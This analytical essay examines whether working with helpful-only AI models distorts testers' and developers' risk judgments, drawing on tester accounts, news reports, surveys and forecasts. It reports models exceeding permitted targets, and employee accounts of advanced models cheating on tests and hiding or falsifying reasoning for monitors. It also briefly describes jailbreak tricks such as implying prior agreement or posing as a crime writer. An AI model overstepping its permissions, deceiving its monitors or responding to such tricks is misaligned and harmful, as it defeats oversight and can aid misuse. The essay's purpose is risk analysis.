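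The reviewers also thought that one automated test, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences, might have understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, or units of text. A million tokens cost about $50 at the public price, and the reviewers put the pay of suitable scientists at $150–250 an hour. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Price is only a rough measure of effort, because a model may do more with $50 than a person can. Anthropic could test whether the budget limited the model by giving it a larger one and checking whether its score rose.

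Their strongest complaint was that no outside organisation appeared to have assessed the model's biological and chemical risk before release, although Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version to study other risks. An outside review was possible, since SecureBio had already reviewed the private evidence behind one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

In this case, the testers' perceptions were a large part of the evidence. If working with a helpful-only model distorts people's judgment, that distortion would have affected the decision almost directly. Yet the people with the most exposure concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, which counts against the view that exposure reliably causes alarm. The threshold was very high, though, and Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic training who want to make known weapons.

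This also happens outside biology. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold but still wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had included a survey of its own staff. Staff impressions can therefore count as evidence even when nobody involved has used a helpful-only version.

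### Tests modelled on a failure

Experience with less restricted models can also change what a company tests next. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is very hard or impossible. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

This is one of the clearest published examples of such an experience shaping a test. It was a sensible response, because the failure was real and could happen again. But a company may test thoroughly for its last accident and neglect other possible failures. It can also fix the particular behaviour without fixing its cause. On September 9, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to explain how one of its tests related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI added that seeing no failures in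 a test doesn't establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

### Publishing one result without the other

The 48% figure is also an example of how an unrestricted result can mislead. A reader who missed the words about safeguards might think that Sol, a product already on sale, went out of bounds in almost half of such tasks. If the product's safeguards cut this behaviour to less than 1% of its previous level, as in OpenAI's earlier experiments, the product's figure would be below 0.5%. Nobody has published the product's figure, so readers have only the unrestricted one.

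Publishing only the results from a helpful-only model can make a product look far more dangerous than it is, as critics of the practice argue. It can also make careful companies look worse than careless ones, because a developer that builds a helpful-only model and reports a high score may get a worse headline than one that tests only the version that refuses harmful requests and reports a low score.

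Publishing only the safeguarded result has a different drawback. If a product scored zero because it refused every question, that score would not help a government decide how well the company must protect the model's parameters from theft.

A safeguarded score can also go out of date whenever a company changes its classifiers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. An unrestricted score for the same model stays roughly accurate until someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

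Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI want companies to report evaluation results from both before and after safeguards are added, which seems right. But to judge the product's risk, readers also need to know how often determined people get past the safeguards and how much work it takes. Companies have good reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help the next attacker. A success rate and a rough description of the effort involved would reveal much less.

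Ordinary users also have an interest in the unrestricted results. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and may interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who reach the model through their own software, an interruption stops the task. Those customers can't judge whether the company's caution justifies these interruptions if they see only how the safeguarded product behaves.

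## Testimony from people who tested unrestricted models

Company reports usually reduce testers' impressions to a few sentences, but some testers have given longer accounts themselves, including when and why they changed their minds. The fullest account comes from Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022.

### Two months with an early GPT-4

Labenz worked at Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI gave Waymark, a customer, a preview of the model that became GPT-4. Labenz recalls in the November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he began using it instead of a search engine almost at once, and soon preferred it to visiting a doctor. When OpenAI's staff asked him whether it might be useful for office work, he thought they had badly underestimated it. He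 asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team, a group of people who try to make a model misbehave.

Labenz dropped his other work and tested the model for two months, for 80 hours a week by his own account. The first version was helpful-only, which he called "purely helpful". When he posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, the model eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, naming people and giving reasons for choosing each one. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described this as a chilling moment.

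Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests. It refused when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible, but answered once he added a few words that made it look as if the model had already agreed. Every simple trick of this kind worked. OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce the problem, although he had plenty of screenshots.

Labenz still told OpenAI he supported releasing GPT-4. He thought even the purely helpful version was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, and that the benefits would far outweigh the harm. He was worried about the next model, because OpenAI's models seemed to be improving faster than its ability to control them. He asked the staff whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before release, and what would happen if a stronger model couldn't be controlled, but they wouldn't tell him.

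On the advice of friends in AI safety, Labenz took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another tester told OpenAI that Labenz was talking to people outside the project, and OpenAI removed him from the red team. The board member then told him the matter would be handled internally.

A few weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and Labenz tried his old prompts on it. Users found many jailbreaks, but breaking the safeguards now took some creativity. He wrote to OpenAI that this was a "major positive update", and he was pleased that the company had tried its safeguards on a weaker model first. By August 2023 he found it hard to imagine a much better situation, given how seriously the leaders of the top AI companies took safety. That November he said things had always been better than they had looked to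 him as a tester.

### What the missing refusals taught him

Only some of Labenz's beliefs depended on using a model that didn't refuse.

| What he believed in late 2022 | Main reason | What he thought a year later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 would transform search and office work | Its ability on ordinary tasks | Still believed it |
| A powerful model isn't safe unless someone makes it safe | The missing refusals | Still believed it |
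| GPT-4 was safe enough to release | The limits of its ability, even without refusals | Still believed it |
| OpenAI had no promising way to control its models | The failure of the version that was supposed to refuse | Had changed his mind after ChatGPT |
| OpenAI might be negligent about safety | The weak safeguards, the staff's silence and the board member's inexperience with GPT-4 | Had changed his mind |

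He learned from the purely helpful version that a model can become very useful without becoming safe. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-4, though researchers have since found that some models learn from their pretraining text to refuse requests. Testing this version also reassured him about the release, because he saw how little serious harm the model could do when it complied with his requests. If it had refused them, he would have had less reason to think the release was safe.

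The two beliefs he later gave up came from trying an unfinished safeguard and knowing nothing of OpenAI's plans for improving it. This fits the argument that testers see a model's abilities more clearly than the safeguards that will surround it. But the remedy in his case was to tell testers more, as he himself recommended to OpenAI. He warned that showing people an unrestricted model and telling them nothing could leave some of them "radicalised".

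Labenz's later opinion of OpenAI may have been too favourable. He based it partly on the company's promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI, but OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024. He also knew that one safeguard still didn't work. As a tester, he had reported a prompt that told the model to trick someone into revealing personal information and openly described this as a crime. The prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, when a new version refused it but still complied with a subtler request. On this task, the public could, without a jailbreak, get roughly the same behaviour he had seen in private.

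Labenz told the full story a year afterward, and he warned that his memory of the board member's words might have changed with retelling. He had kept quiet partly because he didn't want to damage Waymark's relationship with OpenAI. Other testers with similar concerns may have said nothing for similar reasons.

Labenz's case shows that people who use a helpful-only model don't always come to oppose its release. As a single case, it can't show how often testers react as he did, or what he would have believed if he had tested only the version that was supposed to refuse.

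### Other people who tested GPT-4

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of them, reports that they typically spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model and that most earned about $100 an hour. Labenz was unpaid. If he worked 80 hours a week for the whole two months, he spent nearly 700 hours with the model.

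Lauren Kahn, who studies how AI could lead to accidental conflict between countries, spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly a version without safety training. She wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than, say, Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*. She saw it as one more tool for already malicious people. Two weeks later, Murgia quoted her as saying she hadn't expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems.

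Kahn's two statements are compatible, because an answer can be surprisingly detailed and still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. She had compared the model with an alternative, as uplift trials do. She and Labenz also disagreed less about GPT-4 than their tone suggests. Neither thought it could enable a catastrophe, and Labenz worried mainly about its successors. He may have worried more than Kahn because he spent about seventy times as long with the model, but they also differed in expertise and temperament, so their two cases don't establish the reason.

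Andrew White, a chemical engineer, was more alarmed. He used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. When he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, GPT-4 found somewhere to have the compound made. White thought there was a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry. He could see this because the model didn't refuse, but what it could do also depended on the tools he gave it. The testers who spoke to Murgia shared a concern about connecting models to outside tools and information, which would also apply to a model that refused more.

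Some testers of the unrestricted GPT-4 may have underestimated its abilities. Labenz remembers one reporting that it was no better than GPT-3, and blames poor prompts. He thought many of the other testers had little skill at getting a model's best work.

OpenAI chose testers with research or professional experience of particular risks, most of them with ties to English-speaking Western countries. Its *GPT-4 System Card* warns that this probably influenced how they interpreted risks and what they looked for, and probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) also found that a team's make-up shapes its results. Choosing experts can introduce bias, while members of the public hired for the work may lack the time and knowledge to find serious problems.

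A company that hires biosecurity experts to test a model will probably hear a lot about biosecurity, even if the model is more dangerous in some other way. If the company then designs its next tests around their reports, its choice of experts will keep influencing what it looks for.

People who read only the system card could also misjudge the risks. OpenAI often described the early version of GPT-4 because it showed the risks with few safeguards, and said it had picked examples to illustrate particular problems. A reader who missed those explanations could have ended up more worried about the public product than Kahn was about the version without safety training.

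### Alarm about models that may have had safeguards

Models that aren't helpful-only can also frighten testers. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a public transport system. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, so it isn't clear what safeguards it had. The company added some after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

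He was disturbed partly because the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. A multiple-choice test would have missed this because it records only answers to questions written in advance. Open-ended conversations can therefore give developers ideas for better tests, even if they also leave testers too worried.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, reached similar conclusions using public chatbots. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, and got answers about spreading biological material and harming livestock. But Esvelt had already warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years, so the chatbots can't be the original source of his concern.

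The newspaper showed the scientists' transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the practical details could help skilled biologists. This suggests the alarm didn't come only from talking to the chatbots. But the scientists had chosen which conversations to share, and the companies said none contained enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, stressed that plausible-sounding text is far from what someone would need to act.

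Esvelt's conversations support the claim that public models already reveal much of what worries testers, but they don't show that these models reveal everything. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including another scientist's request for instructions to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. When a company updates its public model, outsiders can lose the chance to see such answers, while the company can keep its helpful-only version.

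### Strain and habituation

Testing can also be distressing. The philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that their red-team work took "a deep emotional toll". The public radio station WBUR (2024), which interviewed them, said such work could be traumatic and that some testers wanted more support.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, cite other accounts of testers with nightmares, persistent guilt and hypervigilance, or constant alertness to danger. They think red-teaming can cause a different kind of distress from content moderation because testers play the attacker and help create the harmful material. As evidence that this can be upsetting even when nobody gets hurt, they describe an experiment in which people showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual character they knew wasn't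 real. The reaction was weaker when participants communicated with the character only by text, as most testers do with a chatbot.

Hypervigilance could plausibly make testers overestimate risk. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests that long exposure to disturbing material may change people's beliefs, but it bases this on research into other jobs that involve trauma. Neither paper measured what testers thought about the risks of AI. Much of the distress came from material such as violent or racist content, and a biologist checking a laboratory protocol may not feel similar distress. Pendse and colleagues note that the people who tested models for Anthropic felt positive about the work.

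None of these testers describes getting used to dangerous answers and worrying less as a result. That is weak evidence against habituation, because people may not notice it in themselves and journalists have little reason to interview a tester who has stopped worrying. The UK AI Security Institute's admission that it was too slow to reconsider its use of open internet access comes closer to describing habituation, but it concerns an organisation's decisions rather than a person's feelings.

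Also, no developer seems to have published an account saying that working with an unrestricted model made them calmer. Kahn was an outside tester who wasn't alarmed, which isn't the same as becoming less worried. Labenz did become less worried, but because of better safeguards.

He also writes that using a powerful model before anyone else was thrilling, and that he could understand how people might chase that feeling too far. If developers feel the same way, early access could make them more eager to build the next model even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

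### What employees said in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, which described a much wider disagreement inside the two companies. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

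The sources mainly worried that the models were becoming too strong to control. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Training by trial and error rewards models for passing tests, which also encourages them to cheat, and stronger models are better at cheating. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

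A model can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still cheat on its tasks or hide its reasoning, so employees could have formed these fears while using safety-trained models. Mills's account is therefore weak evidence about the effect of helpful-only models. It is better evidence about what happens when people work with models stronger than those available to the public.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility began in training. It added that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied in its reply that its employees had such fears.

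The number of employees who share these worries is unknown. Mills's sources were anonymous, and some who described the debates worked outside the two companies. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think the models are under control. Two dozen sources are enough to show a serious dispute, but not what most employees think.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, took the report seriously. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) argued that calling the models powerful was too vague, and that it mattered more whether people could control them and whether they had internet access. He had already described language models as reckless and hard to control in 2022, so an outsider could reach the same general view using public models. But he relied on Mills's reporting for the newest models, so he isn't an independent witness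 to them.

### Why insiders might be more alarmed

Self-selection could explain part of the difference between insiders and outsiders, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years above 10%. In 2019, before any of today's models existed, he was already writing about models that might deceive their trainers. Labenz fits this explanation less well. He came to GPT-4 as an excited customer and asked about safety work only after he had seen what the model could do. But he already had friends in AI safety, who may have influenced how he interpreted what he saw.

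Commercial motives could also influence this testimony. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (September 2026) notes that critics may hear "fear-based marketing" when a company warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to build stronger models. That explanation fits company leaders better than anonymous employees who say that a product should never go on sale and that their executives may put profit first. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, suggests that such worries may be the next best way to slow the industry down if governments don't act. Some employees may well speak to reporters for that reason. But most people who want to slow AI down presumably think it is dangerous, so this motive doesn't show that they are exaggerating.

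Colleagues can influence one another too. Axios contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI for searches and emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches models improve all day and then spends evenings and weekends discussing the future of humanity with similar people. When people who talk to one another this much agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much weaker:

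effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their opinions. If 25 employees' opinions have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as two independent opinions (25 / 13). With a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much as seven. Nobody has measured the real correlation. It could be high because employees copy one another or because they have all seen the same test results, and in the second case their shared view could still be correct.

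Finally, insiders may be more alarmed because they know more. They use new models early, see results from models still in training, and can run models for longer. Parekh estimates that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in 36 hours, about ten times what a customer on a $200-a-month plan could use in that time. An employee may therefore see behavior that an ordinary customer wouldn't, even with the same model and safeguards.

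Outsiders can eventually check some of what insiders report. OpenAI released GPT-4 about five months after Labenz finished testing it, so anyone could check his claims about its abilities, which were largely right. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, outsiders will need another way to check employees' claims, such as the inside access that METR has had.

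## Surveys and forecasts of developers and outsiders

Individual testers' accounts can't show how common their reactions are. Surveys reach many more people, but researchers usually group respondents by profession or employer, not by which models they have used. Forecasting studies help show whether experts distinguish what an unrestricted model can do from the risk of a product with safeguards.

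### What worries AI researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

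Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, such as human extinction or AI taking over. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% wrote about keeping AI under control or in line with human values.

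The 3.4% is a share of people, not a probability, and the others don't necessarily think the risk is negligible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still name misinformation because it is already happening. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers for a probability, and the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, according to Fortune (2026).

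The two teams also disagree about how much working closely with AI qualifies people to predict its future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports on a later survey in the AI Impacts series, argues that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about its future. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of what will happen. They cite sociological work predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed.

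Existential risk may also be the wrong answer to look for, because a helpful-only model mainly shows what people could do with AI's help. Using one might make someone more likely to name malicious use, which was already the top worry.

### Why industry is a poor substitute for exposure

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was consistent between academia and industry. If working in industry made people much more afraid of extinction, the figure should have been higher there.

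This is only weak evidence about helpful-only models, because most industry researchers never handle a frontier developer's unrestricted version. Someone who builds fraud detectors for a bank counts as industry too. Suppose that 2% of the industry respondents had used a helpful-only model, and that this made them ten times as likely to name existential risk, at 34% instead of 3.4%. The share for industry as a whole would be:

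0.02 × 34% + 0.98 × 3.4% = 4.0%

At most about 850 of the answers came from industry, so chance alone could move the industry figure by about a percentage point either way, and the survey could easily have missed a tenfold effect.

The team did find that researchers at companies were more likely than those in other sectors to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Among AI researchers as a whole, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey. Self-selection could explain this gap, as with the nuclear workers.

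The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed a panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found no systematic differences between the predictions of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The questions were mostly about how fast AI would improve and spread, not how dangerous it was.

Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. Staff at leading AI companies were also less willing to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to those who responded. This weighting corrects for their small number, but not for any difference between them and colleagues who did not respond. The two groups could differ if staff with the most sensitive knowledge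 are the least free to answer.

### Familiarity with safety ideas

People's knowledge of AI safety could matter more than where they work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people invited. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.

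Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The worry could also have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Field's sample is too small to support many conclusions about developers. Average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. All nine averages that Field reports for industry are consistent with 14 respondents, and those for safety researchers are consistent with only seven. If two of the 14 had each answered one point lower, the gap between industry and academia would have shrunk by almost half. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge,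 so they can't stand in for the people who test models at AI companies.

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. One passage was a vivid scenario set in the near future, and another was a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects.

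The vivid scenario did not affect experts more than the article did, which counts a little against the idea that memorable examples easily distort expert judgment. However, a few minutes of reading is a far weaker exposure than weeks of using a model that answers everything, and only 87 people continued past this part of the survey.

### Staff at frontier companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, separated staff at frontier AI companies from other researchers. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 people about whether AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own progress. The interviewees included seven people who worked at frontier companies, four who had left them and nine academics.

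Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so the worry extended beyond the companies. The groups differed more over how close the risk was. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

One former company researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience, because people inside the companies remember how weak models were two years earlier and which sceptical arguments have since proved false. This is exposure to rapid progress rather than to models that don't refuse requests. A chatbot user who remembers earlier models could have some of the same experience.

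Other explanations had less to do with evidence. Leaders at the companies encourage staff to discuss such scenarios, whereas an academic who raises them risks looking like a crank. Some interviewees said that committed believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate if they need to please investors. Interviews can't measure how much each explanation matters. The sample also wasn't random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional contacts.

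By 2026 many more employees had expressed concern publicly. In July, more than 1,300 staff at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Fortune reported. That is too many people to dismiss as a fringe, but the letter can't show what share of staff are worried, because only people who agreed with it signed. Signers could also want the tools without thinking a disaster is likely.

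### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 experienced forecasters, how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. They defined the event as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and asked for its probability in 2028 under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

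| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza case, the experts expected AI to add 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk without the protective measures and 0.1 points with them, a reduction of about nine-tenths in the added risk. They therefore distinguished between a dangerous ability and a dangerous product.

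The experts may have done so because the researchers described the protective measures and asked for a new estimate. A tester who has spent weeks with a helpful-only model may form an opinion without such a reminder. Most of the experts were also biologists or policy researchers, so their answers don't show whether people who use unrestricted models would make the same distinction.

The 0.4% figure reflects the combined effect of several measures. Companies would have to keep their models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Screening would also hinder someone who had stolen the model. The figure therefore doesn't show how much protection the experts attributed to the company's own safeguards, so developers can't use it to estimate how well refusals and classifiers work.

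### How good the forecasts were

Most participants thought models would not match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts had misjudged how fast models were improving, and a helpful-only version of an older model would not necessarily have corrected them. Safeguards that hid the ability were probably not the main cause of this mistake, since GPT-5.6 Sol later scored about the same on the virology test with and without its refusals.

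Early access to stronger models might have made developers' forecasts differ from outsiders'. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the longest software task that models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic's staff had been using that model for weeks before the survey opened.

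Experts made the opposite mistake when they predicted what people would achieve with a model's help. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial with its outcome. The forecasters included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They estimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

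| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated the novices. They thought 30% of novices would succeed without a model, perhaps because the work seems easy to people who do it every day. They expected models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. There were so few virologists that these differences could be due to chance. Still, the specialists a company relies on to interpret a helpful-only model's answers may know the science well but misjudge what a beginner can do with it.

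Parry and colleagues also measured how the result changed forecasters' beliefs about risk. Before seeing it, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Some of the models in the trial ran without their biosecurity safeguards, so the forecasters were learning about less restricted models, but they read a written result rather than using the models themselves. They also saw one another's forecasts, which may account for part of the change.

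The change was small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Two developers could react in the same way to a helpful-only model, and their risk estimates could still differ by much more than the model had changed either one.

The two studies are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert expected a 1.5% annual risk if models matched the top virologists. The second group made its forecasts after o3 had matched them, yet its median was still 0.3%. The second group was made up of different people, including more superforecasters, and some of them may have been counting on safeguards. A new ability may also seem more dangerous when people imagine it than after it has arrived and nothing has happened.

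### What the surveys don't record

None of these surveys records who has used a helpful-only model, for how long, or what they believed before using it. Comparing industry with academia doesn't solve this problem, because some academics test unrestricted models for companies and some company engineers may never use one.

The length of exposure matters too. A survey that recorded only whether someone had ever used such a model would put Kahn's ten hours with GPT-4 in the same category as Labenz's hundreds.

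The hardest gap to fill afterwards is the lack of data on what people believed before they used the model. Suppose a company's testers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% on average, and its other staff put it at 6%. If the testers already believed 12% when they started, using the model didn't change their estimate. If they started at 6%, their estimate doubled, and if they started at 20%, the work lowered it. A single survey would give the same 12% and 6% in all three cases, however many people answered it.
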